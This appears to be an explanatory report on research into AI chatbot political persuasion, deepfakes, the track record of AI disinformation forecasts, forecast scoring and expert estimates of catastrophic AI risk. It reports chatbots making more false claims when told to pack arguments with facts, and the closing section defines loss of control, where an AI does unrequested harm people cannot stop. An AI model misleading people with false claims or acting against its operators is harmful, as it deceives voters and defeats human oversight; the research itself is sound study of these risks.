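Lawmakers often require labels on AI fakes, but experiments on written persuasion give little reason to think labels make AI-written text less persuasive. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot introduce itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI. It was equally persuasive either way, immediately and five weeks later.

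This result may not carry over to video. A label on a written argument identifies its author without changing the quality of the argument. A fake video persuades partly by seeming to record a real event, and viewers can learn from a label that the event never happened. To test whether they still think less of the politician afterward, researchers need to compare three groups: people shown the fake with a label, people shown it without one, and people shown no fake. If the first group still thinks less of the politician than the third, the label has not removed the video's influence.

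### Conversations about candidates and policies

Chatbots have produced much larger effects than fake videos. In a paper published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could shift people's preferences between real candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,306 US citizens to a chatbot arguing for Trump or one arguing for Harris, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. They rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after a chat of about six minutes.

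*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while a pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, opponents of a candidate moved by about 10 points. The largest shift came among some 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The shifts were probably smaller in the Harris–Trump experiment because few Americans were still undecided about Trump.

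About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to the paper's accompanying commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

People can move along this scale without changing their vote. Someone who goes from 10 to 14 out of 100 in favour of Harris, for example, still votes for Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as roughly four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020, but the ad figures come from earlier experiments with different participants, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

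In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion about policies instead of candidates. They had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations with adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points, and a small open model that could run on a laptop moved it by about 6.

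The researchers then trained another model to predict which of the small model's draft replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the small model's effect to about 9 points, at least as large as that of an earlier version of GPT-4o. Using ten times as much computation to train a model added only about 1.6 points. A rule that covers only the largest models would therefore miss some capable persuaders.

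Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point. That counts against the common warning that AI will sway elections mainly by tailoring its messages to each voter.

The evidence is less clear on whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. In these experiments, chatting with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. But Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which deep conversations with a bot worked no better than a single basic argument. If a simple message works as well, persuasion becomes much easier to spread, because people don't have to agree to a conversation first.

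### More claims and less accuracy

The most effective instruction Hackenburg and colleagues tried was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. It raised the average effect on opinion from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it also made the models less accurate. With this instruction, 62 per cent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining every persuasive technique they tested would move opinion by about 16 points, or 26 among people who initially disagreed. They estimated that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent across their experiments.

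This does not mean that falsehoods persuade better than facts. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly, but it did not become more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author on both this paper and the *Nature* one, told Science News that a model that needs many facts will eventually run out of good ones. If he is right, the models make false claims because they make so many claims, and a rule that forced chatbots to be accurate would protect voters from false beliefs but do less to limit how much chatbots could persuade them.

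In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had instructed them to stick to facts.

### Newer models and expert humans

Experiments in 2026 mostly confirm that chatbots persuade people and suggest that newer ones are more persuasive. In a 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues found that two of Anthropic's Claude models were about as persuasive as videos and ads made by people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven later models on 19,145 people. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

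The newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much as the older ones, with a median of 614 words in the first new experiment compared with 281 in the last old one. Some of the improvement may come from length rather than skill. Chen and colleagues measured opinion only immediately after the conversation, so their experiments don't show whether the extra effect lasts.

They also did not consistently reproduce the benefit of fact-filled arguments. The instruction that had worked best in the British experiments made Claude more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from about 20 points to 11. Advice on making a chatbot more or less persuasive may therefore not carry over from one model to another.

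*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who argue professionally or competitively. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions, who chose the issues with their teammates and got about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat on a non-political topic did, and AI moved it a further 4.6 points. Most of the debaters later returned for coaching that let them practise against the AI, but it was still more persuasive than they were, by 4.1 points.

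The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. A higher share of false claims barely affected whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, the head of Convos, a company that sells AI texting to campaigns, describes bots that send a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. A bot that writes such short texts loses much of the advantage that AI had over the debaters, although the AI was still about as persuasive as a well-prepared champion even when it was slowed down.

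### From opinions to actions

Changing people's opinions helps a campaign only if it leads them to vote. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured behaviour directly by having chatbots ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a non-political chat.

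Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, how much a chatbot changed opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it collected (correlation 0.05). Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A chatbot could therefore help a campaign by getting the campaign's supporters to vote, even if it changed nobody's mind. Experiments that measure only opinions would not detect this effect.

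But voting usually takes more effort than signing a petition, which takes a minute or two. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested a chatbot that gives voters information and found no clear effect on whether people said they had voted or on which way they voted. The chatbot was built to inform, so this result is weak evidence about chatbots built to persuade, which could still affect turnout.

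The effects on opinion also fade. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026 they went back to participants in the contest with the debaters and other human persuaders, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign would do best to hold its conversations close to election day or keep repeating them, though the experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

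### From the laboratory to an election

Participants in these experiments got paid to talk to a chatbot. To estimate what the same chatbot would do in an election, one has to allow for the voters who never hear from it, those who ignore it and those who forget what it told them. As a first approximation,

change in support = effect × share reached × share who have the conversation × share of the effect that lasts

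Campaigns have begun to produce figures on how many voters will converse with an AI. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, an AI assistant supporting the liberal candidate texted more than 1.1 million voters, and just over 10,000, or about 1 per cent, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). A partner at Vector Political, another AI texting firm, told NPR that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, 0.5 to 2 per cent of the people contacted exchange ten or more texts.

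The scenarios below use invented round numbers of about this size. The effect is the change in support, in percentage points, among people who have the conversation.

| Illustrative scenario | Reached | Have the conversation | Effect | Lasts | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign texts half the voters | 50% | 1% | 10 | 40% | 0.02 points |
| Same campaign, more persuasive model | 50% | 1% | 15 | 40% | 0.03 points |
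| Chatbot that voters already use | 50% | 20% | 10 | 40% | 0.4 points |
| Same chatbot, just before the vote | 50% | 20% | 10 | 100% | 1 point |
| Same chatbot, voters with firm views | 50% | 20% | 3 | 33% | 0.1 points |

In an electorate of a million, the campaign in the top row would gain about 200 votes. If all of them came from the opponent, the margin would change by 400, which could decide a very close race but hardly any others.

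Making the model 50 per cent more persuasive adds only 100 votes, whereas getting 20 per cent of people to talk to it instead of 1 per cent adds 3,800. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that research has focused too much on how persuasive each message is. This calculation supports that view, at least while so few people talk to the model.

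The formula probably overstates the result in some ways. It treats a shift in opinion as a shift in votes, which the American results give good reason to doubt. It also leaves out the opposing campaign, and if both campaigns run equally good chatbots, they may move many voters in opposite directions and barely change the total. Finally, it assumes that people who answer a text message are as open to persuasion as people who sign up for a paid survey.

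It could also understate the result, because it leaves out turnout. The petition experiments suggest that chatbots might be better at getting supporters to vote than at changing minds. If so, the formula should use their effect on turnout, which nobody has yet measured in an election.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues made a similar calculation in 2025 using real recruitment costs. They found that a conversation about college fees raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points after a month, and they used the one-month figure to calculate the cost of persuasion. They then bought ads on Meta inviting people to talk to a chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, which worked out to $74 per lasting change of mind. That fell to $53 when they offered people a dollar to talk, and to $48 when they recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people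 to answer surveys. They estimated that persuading a voter with ordinary video ads costs $100.

The comparison depends almost entirely on how much of each measured effect is assumed to remain outside the experiment. A video that people watch attentively in a survey has less effect when it interrupts something they wanted to see, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 per cent, because field studies usually find tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. For the chatbot, the researchers assumed that the whole effect would remain.

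With the experts' median answer, ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. With the 1 per cent figure for ads, the chatbot is cheaper only if it keeps at least 48 to 74 per cent of its survey effect, depending on the method of recruitment. It may well keep more of its effect than an ad does, because people choose to have a conversation. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid survey participants did, so it is unlikely to keep its full effect. The estimate of $48 to $74 is therefore best read as a lower bound on the chatbot's cost per persuaded voter.

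Getting people into conversations was a bigger obstacle than price. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad, 73 wrote at least two messages in a conversation. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes, or 0.04 per cent of the people reached. Chen and colleagues think this estimate may be too high, because people respond more readily to ads from a university than to ads from other sponsors.

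### Why experiments and elections seem to disagree

Laboratory studies have found shifts of 10 points, but no effect has been detected in real elections. This is partly because the two bodies of evidence concern different uses of AI. People who tracked the 2024 elections mostly counted fake images, audio and videos, while the large laboratory effects come from conversations with AI. There is little disagreement about deepfakes. Barari and colleagues found them about as harmful to a politician as an attack ad, and Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote. An effect that small would be very hard to detect in an election result.

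For chatbots, low reach is enough to explain the gap between laboratory and election results. A change of 0.02 points is far too small for any poll to detect. But the election results are only compatible with the laboratory results and do not confirm them, because they would look the same if chatbots could persuade only paid survey participants.

The reach of AI persuasion may not stay low. About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). A campaign that texts strangers has to persuade them to reply, but someone who controlled a popular assistant would already have an audience. The persuasion could also be hard to notice. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist at Northwestern University, suggested to Science News that a person might ask a chatbot about dinner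 and hear that the dish is Kamala Harris's favourite. No election so far has tested this kind of persuasion, so the clean record of 2024 offers little reassurance about it.

Testing a chatbot's safeguards, for example by checking whether it refuses to write a false story about polling places, shows how easily someone could obtain the story but not whether it would keep anyone from voting. In August 2026 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, published a brief on whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation. Hendrix (2026) discusses the brief with one of its authors in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

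Campaigns could measure the effect on voters by randomising people after they reply to a text, giving half of them the chatbot and the other half a fixed message. With 10,000 replies, that trial could detect a difference in turnout of about 3 percentage points among the people who had the conversation. Randomising who gets a text would probably fail. If the group in Wisconsin had picked 100,000 of its 1.1 million voters at random and not texted them, comparing turnout records could have detected a difference of about half a percentage point. But if only 1 per cent of people reply, and talking to the bot makes each of them 10 points more likely to vote, turnout rises by only 0.1 points.

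## The record of forecasts about AI disinformation

Since 2019 many people have predicted that AI would bring a flood of disinformation, and enough time has passed to check the best-known predictions. These predictions mix claims about what AI could make, how much of it would circulate, and what effect it would have. A forecaster can be right that AI will write convincing fake news but wrong that people will use it much or that it will change readers' minds.

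### GPT-2 and the 2020 election

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 and explained why the company would release only a much smaller version. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It gave no probability or date for these misuses, and said it was not sure that withholding the model was right.

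OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. MIT Technology Review reported that the first version had been 8 per cent of the full model's size and the next was about a quarter. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI reported after six months that its research partners had confirmed that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very difficult to detect, but that it had found no malicious use of the versions it had released. It published the full model that November.

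OpenAI was therefore right about what the model could write, but the misuse it feared did not occur. The staged release is probably not the reason, because OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, although some of them also held theirs back at first. Casado is fair to call GPT-2 a false alarm, but it did little damage, since the precaution delayed one model by nine months and OpenAI could end it at any time.

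The next warnings concerned the 2020 US election. In August 2020, Business Insider's *This political consultant wrote a book on deepfakes* reported Nina Schick's warning of a coming disinformation crisis. Kapoor and Narayanan say in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on 78 deepfakes that such fears about 2020 did not come true.

Schick gave two reasons for this in an April 2021 podcast interview by Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*. She said that propagandists did not need deepfakes because older methods already worked so well, and that a sophisticated fake video was harder to make than "hysterical" reporting suggested. If difficulty had been the main obstacle, deepfakes should have overtaken cheap fakes once the tools improved, but by 2024 the tools were much better and cheap fakes were still far more common.

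### Where the 90 per cent claim came from

The most widely repeated number in this debate is an estimate that as much as 90 per cent of online content might be synthetic by 2026. It appears in *Facing reality* (2022), a report on deepfakes from Europol, the EU's police agency. The report attributes the estimate to experts and cites only Schick's 2020 book for it.

In the 2021 interview, Schick said that some experts she had talked to expected up to 90 per cent of *audiovisual* content to be synthetic by the end of the decade, and she called this "a really punchy stat". Riva Media, a speaker agency, also gives the date in her book as 2030 on its page *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*. Europol's version has a deadline four years earlier and covers text as well as sound and pictures.

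Harrison's *Experts*, an article about the Europol report, quoted the agency's "may be" but dropped that caution in its full headline, which said that 90 per cent of online content "will be" AI-generated. In July 2023, Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* reported estimates that the share could soon reach 99 per cent or more.

Schick did not name the experts. One may have been Victor Riparbelli, who runs the AI video company Synthesia. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls predicting around 2020 that 95 per cent of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. Schick advises Synthesia, according to Riva Media, and she praised the company in the interview just before quoting the 90 per cent figure. This evidence is only circumstantial. If he was one of the experts, though, people who read "experts estimate" could not have known that one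 of them had a commercial reason to expect a lot of AI video.

Riparbelli now says the share is hard to measure. The best available figures cover only written articles. Graphite, a digital marketing firm, analysed more than 65,000 randomly selected web articles of at least 100 words and concluded that AI was generating more than half, according to a commentary quoted by the claim-checking site Lenz. AI writes as many articles as humans do, according to the title of another Graphite study listed by UTS (2026). So AI's share of written articles is roughly half, subject to errors in Graphite's AI-detection software.

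That is well short of 90 per cent, though a large change from 2020. The figure also covers what people publish, which can be very different from what they read. Graphite reported in 2025 that humans had written 86 per cent of the articles that ranked in Google's search results.

The claim was about the amount of synthetic content online, not the amount of disinformation. Europol noted that people make most synthetic media for games, to improve services or for other harmless purposes. If 90 per cent of online content were synthetic, nearly all of it could be advertisements and product descriptions.

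### Warnings from 2022 to 2024

Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, warned that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation". In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone leaked it. Anyone could then run a capable model without a company's safeguards, and many experts expected an explosion of scams and disinformation.

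Some warnings were more careful. In *Political Disinformation and AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called generative AI uniquely suited to internet propaganda but added that nobody yet knew how effective it would be.

Counts of AI disinformation in the 2024 elections showed no large wave, but they are much better evidence against a wave of deepfakes than against a wave of AI-written propaganda. They mostly covered images, audio and video, while LLaMA and the first version of ChatGPT produced text. Fact-checkers are also more likely to notice a fake video of a president than a machine-written comment, which looks like any other comment.

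The most prominent warning came from the World Economic Forum, which surveyed more than 1,400 experts, policymakers and business leaders in September 2023. In January 2024, the Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) announced that the respondents considered misinformation and disinformation the biggest risk of the next two years. The full report, *The Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), stated that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" in that period.

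The ranking sounds more dramatic than the ratings behind it. Respondents rated the likely severity of each risk from 1 to 7, and misinformation came first with an average of 4.7, while war between states came fifth with 4.2. These ratings are not estimates of probability, and a ranking always puts something first, even if all the risks are mild.

The Forum's two-year forecast period ended in January 2026, and nobody has shown that AI fakes changed a national election result during it. Romania's annulled election was a radical disruption, and the Forum's category includes false information made without AI. But false content was not the main allegation there, and Romania is only one country. In a separate survey, business leaders in India had ranked misinformation as the biggest threat to their country, but Kapoor and Narayanan report that people there used deepfakes more for trolling than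 for spreading false information.

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) again ranked misinformation first on its list of risks for the next two years. Respondents answered in September and October 2024, after most of that year's big elections but before the American one. The report also acknowledged that its respondents two years earlier had overlooked armed conflict as a leading two-year risk.

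In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), misinformation fell to second on the two-year list, behind "geoeconomic confrontation", which covers sanctions, trade restrictions and similar measures. When respondents were asked for the top risk of 2026, 18 per cent chose geoeconomic confrontation, 14 per cent armed conflict and 7 per cent misinformation, which came fifth. In the 2024 report's forecast for 2026, geoeconomic confrontation ranked 14th. The two surveys asked different questions, so this is only a rough check on the forecast, but respondents' view of 2026 changed considerably between them.

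| Forecast | Claim | Deadline | About | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | GPT-2 writes text good enough for fake news | None | What AI can make | Correct |
| OpenAI, February 2019 | People might misuse GPT-2 for fake news, abuse and spam | None | Circulation | No malicious use found in the first six months |
| Business Insider, August 2020 | Better deepfakes raise the danger of election interference | None, but published before the 2020 election | Effect | Not borne out in 2020 |
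| Europol, 2022 | Up to 90% of online content may be synthetic | 2026 | Circulation | About half of articles; unknown for other content |
| Communications of the ACM, after ChatGPT's launch | A tidal wave of misinformation is almost certain | None | Circulation | Few fakes counted in 2024; text mostly uncounted |
| World Economic Forum, January 2024 | False information may radically disrupt several elections | January 2026 | Effect | One annulled election, with little link to AI fakes |

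Forecasts of what AI could produce held up best. Forecasts of how widely this material would circulate were too high or too early, although AI advertising in the 2026 midterms shows that use can grow very quickly after a slow start. Forecasts of large effects on elections held up worst, and they are also the hardest to check.

This is a list of famous warnings, and warnings often become famous because they are extreme. A random sample of researchers' forecasts from the time might be more accurate.

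### The forecasts of small impact

Some researchers predicted that the effects of AI disinformation would be small. In March 2023, ten days after Meta announced LLaMA, Narayanan and Kapoor published *The LLaMA is out of the bag* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that the cost of writing lies was not what limited influence operations. They also said that if reports of malicious use remained conspicuously absent over the next few months, people should rethink the risk. Few others in this debate proposed such a test.

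In 2024, they looked back using a different test and said they had seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with language models. Sceptics are more likely to be proved right under this test. If a propagandist had used LLaMA to write a thousand posts that nobody read, that would have been malicious use under the first test but not persuasion under the second.

*How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, their longer essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute from June 2023, illustrates the argument with a hoax. An AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a brief panic and affected the stock market. The picture was crude, with fence bars that blurred into each other. It spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark and looked like a news organisation, and verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers shared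 it. An old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well.

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) challenged the common fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. On quantity, they argued that demand for misinformation is limited, a point Simon and Altay repeated in 2025. They also noted that a small group of people who distrust institutions or are strongly partisan consume most misinformation.

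They answered the concern about quality partly with a calculation. People see far more reliable news than misinformation, and AI can improve both. For misinformation to gain the upper hand, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. On personalisation, they cited evidence that targeted political messages have limited effects.

Much of Simon and colleagues' argument has held up. The 2024 elections went roughly as they expected, and the later British experiments found little benefit from personalising a chatbot's arguments. But the elections support their conclusion more than their reasoning, because other explanations fit the same result. They also drew mostly on evidence from rich democracies and said they could not rule out larger harm elsewhere.

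They were less accurate about persuasion. They expected the effects of political advertising to stay small "because persuasion is difficult", but within about two years chatbots in experiments were shifting opinions several times as much as a typical political ad. In a footnote, they set aside as "entirely speculative" the idea that chatbots might pose as real people, form relationships with large numbers of users and then feed them misinformation. The technical part of that idea is no longer speculative, although the AI assistant that texted Wisconsin voters in 2026 fell far short of the full scheme.

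Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this better, writing in a March 2023 essay that personalised conversation, more than cheaply produced text, was probably the biggest threat from language models in both disinformation and fraud.

### Sexual deepfakes and voice-cloning fraud

The same two sceptics expected AI to do serious harm outside politics. Their June 2023 essay contrasts these harms with political disinformation, and the comparison has held up well since. Political disinformation has to reach many people before it can matter, and AI does not make reaching them cheaper. A sexual deepfake can devastate the person it depicts even if few others see it, and a scam needs only one victim. Because these harms do not depend on an audience, cheaper production leads directly to more of them.

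Sexual deepfakes were already common by then. Kapoor and Narayanan cite figures showing that 96 per cent of the deepfakes shared online in 2019 were pornographic and more than 90 per cent of the victims were women. Europol cites Sensity, a company that tracks deepfakes, which counted 85,047 deepfake videos in December 2020 and found that the number was doubling every six months. Europol's report, which spread the 90 per cent claim, also warned that deepfakes could facilitate nonconsensual pornography, child sexual exploitation, extortion and fraud.

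AI-generated child abuse material has since grown especially fast. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024 (*AI-generated child abuse material surges in Europe, data shows*, 2026). Such counts depend on where analysts look, but no plausible change in searching could explain a rise of more than 250-fold.

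Voice cloning followed a similar course. By 2023 an employee had sent €220,000 to a foreign account because he thought his boss had authorised it, and a couple had paid 21,000 Canadian dollars because they thought their son needed it for legal fees. Europol describes a case in which criminals used an executive's cloned voice to obtain $35 million. A few seconds of audio are now enough for a convincing clone, and some large retailers report more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day, according to the University at Buffalo (2026).

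The total cost of this fraud is harder to establish. The US Federal Trade Commission received reports of $2.95 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2024, but that figure covers all such scams, most of which may not have used AI. Some scams that used cloned voices would also have succeeded with an ordinary phone call, so even a complete count of them would overstate the risk that AI adds.

These warnings were easier to get right than the ones about elections, because the harms had already begun. The first deepfakes to appear online, in 2017, were pornographic, and fraudsters were using cloned voices by 2019. Forecasters were extending an observed trend rather than predicting a harm with no known victims. Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is more impressive than the forecast itself, because readers could use it to judge in advance which fears to take seriously.

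### How forecasts are scored

Scoring a forecast requires a probability and *resolution criteria*, which specify what has to happen, by when, and who decides whether it did. Most of the warnings above lack at least one of these. "Almost certain" is close to a probability, but there is no agreed measure of how much misinformation makes a tidal wave. The Forum gave a deadline, but "may radically disrupt" contains no probability and no definition of disruption, so the forecast was consistent with both the collapse of the elections and no disruption at all. A claim that AI "could destabilise" a society has the same problem, because one reader may take it to mean a 5 per cent chance and another 60 per cent.

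The Forum could have given a 40 per cent probability that, by 10 January 2026, courts or electoral authorities in at least three countries would cancel a national election and cite online disinformation as a reason. People might still argue about borderline cases, but far less.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

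Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose that in early 2024 three forecasters considered two questions. The first was whether, by the end of 2025, a court would overturn a US federal election because of an AI fake, which did not happen. The second was whether the Internet Watch Foundation would find at least ten times as many AI-generated abuse videos in 2025 as in 2024, which it did.

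| Forecaster | Overturned election | Tenfold rise in videos | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about everything | 80% | 80% | (0.64 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.34 |
| Sceptical about everything | 10% | 10% | (0.01 + 0.81) ÷ 2 = 0.41 |
| Judges each harm separately | 10% | 80% | (0.01 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.025 |

Both forecasters with a uniform attitude to AI did worse than someone who had answered 50 per cent to every question. Two questions are too few to rank real forecasters, and a serious comparison would need dozens.

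The score also gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who believes that an event is 70 per cent likely and reports 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). If they exaggerate and report 100 per cent, they can expect a worse score of 0.30. People who issue public warnings have an incentive to exaggerate, because dramatic forecasts get more attention and forecasters are rarely penalised for being wrong.

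### Forecasts of AI capability

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to score, because researchers can test for those abilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament on risks to humanity. The participants were subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute reviewed the questions whose deadlines had passed.

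Both groups had underestimated AI. They had predicted the best scores models would reach by mid-2025 on three benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and questions about long texts. They had also estimated when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI reached that level in July 2025.

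| Result by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmark (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Academic knowledge benchmark (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Long-text benchmark (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question alone, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, both close to the worst possible. One such miss would mean little, because good forecasters sometimes give low probabilities to things that happen, but these forecasters missed four times in the same direction. The four misses are not fully independent, though, since a general improvement in language models would raise all four results.

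The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had been resolved, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. The superforecasters underestimated AI despite their general skill, and the experts did somewhat better on these four questions.

People have tended to underestimate AI's capabilities and, at least in elections, overestimate its immediate effects. A benchmark score depends mainly on what a few companies build, while an effect on an election also depends on whether campaigns adopt the tool, platforms spread what it produces and voters care. Forecasters who assume that these steps will quickly follow a new capability will usually predict effects too early.

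Predicted dates for advanced AI capabilities have recently moved much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reports that all its forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

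The tournament results are a reason not to dismiss such forecasts just because they sound extreme, but they do not show that this one is right, since forecasters who have been too slow can overcorrect. This forecast can at least be scored soon. The group also puts the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. If that does not happen, a forecast of 65 per cent will score 0.42 and one of 35 per cent will score 0.12. If it does, the scores will be reversed. People will first have to agree on what counts as "virtually all tasks".

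## Evidence on catastrophic AI risk before any catastrophe

Once the deadline had passed, researchers could score forecasts of whether an AI would win a gold medal in mathematics. No one would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction, and scoring a forecast of a smaller catastrophe means waiting for the harm it was meant to help prevent. Evidence about such events therefore has to come from expert judgement or from observing some of the steps that would lead to them.

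An observation is evidence of a danger if it is more likely when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose someone puts the chance of a danger at 1 per cent, then sees a test result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. They should raise their estimate to about 9 per cent. A result that is equally likely either way should leave the estimate at 1 per cent, however alarming it sounds.

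The same observation can be good evidence of one AI danger and poor evidence of another. In *misuse*, a person directs an AI system to do harm, for example by attacking a power company's network or helping to make a pathogen. In *loss of control*, an AI system does harm that nobody asked for, and people cannot stop it. A test showing that a model can break into networks is more direct evidence of misuse risk, because many people already want to do that. For loss of control, someone would also have to show that a model might break into networks against its operators' wishes.

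### Experts' estimates of extinction

The forecasting tournament that underestimated AI's progress in mathematics also asked participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report the answers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
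| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

If a rule is worth adopting only when the probability is above 2 per cent, the AI experts' median estimate would justify it but the superforecasters' would not. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with money at stake, and few changed their minds. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

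In January 2024, the research group AI Impacts released a much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, so Tokson's claim that a majority of experts did so holds for only some wordings. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond.

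More recent work has not narrowed the range. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the risk at 25 per cent and a sceptical group put it at 0.1 per cent.

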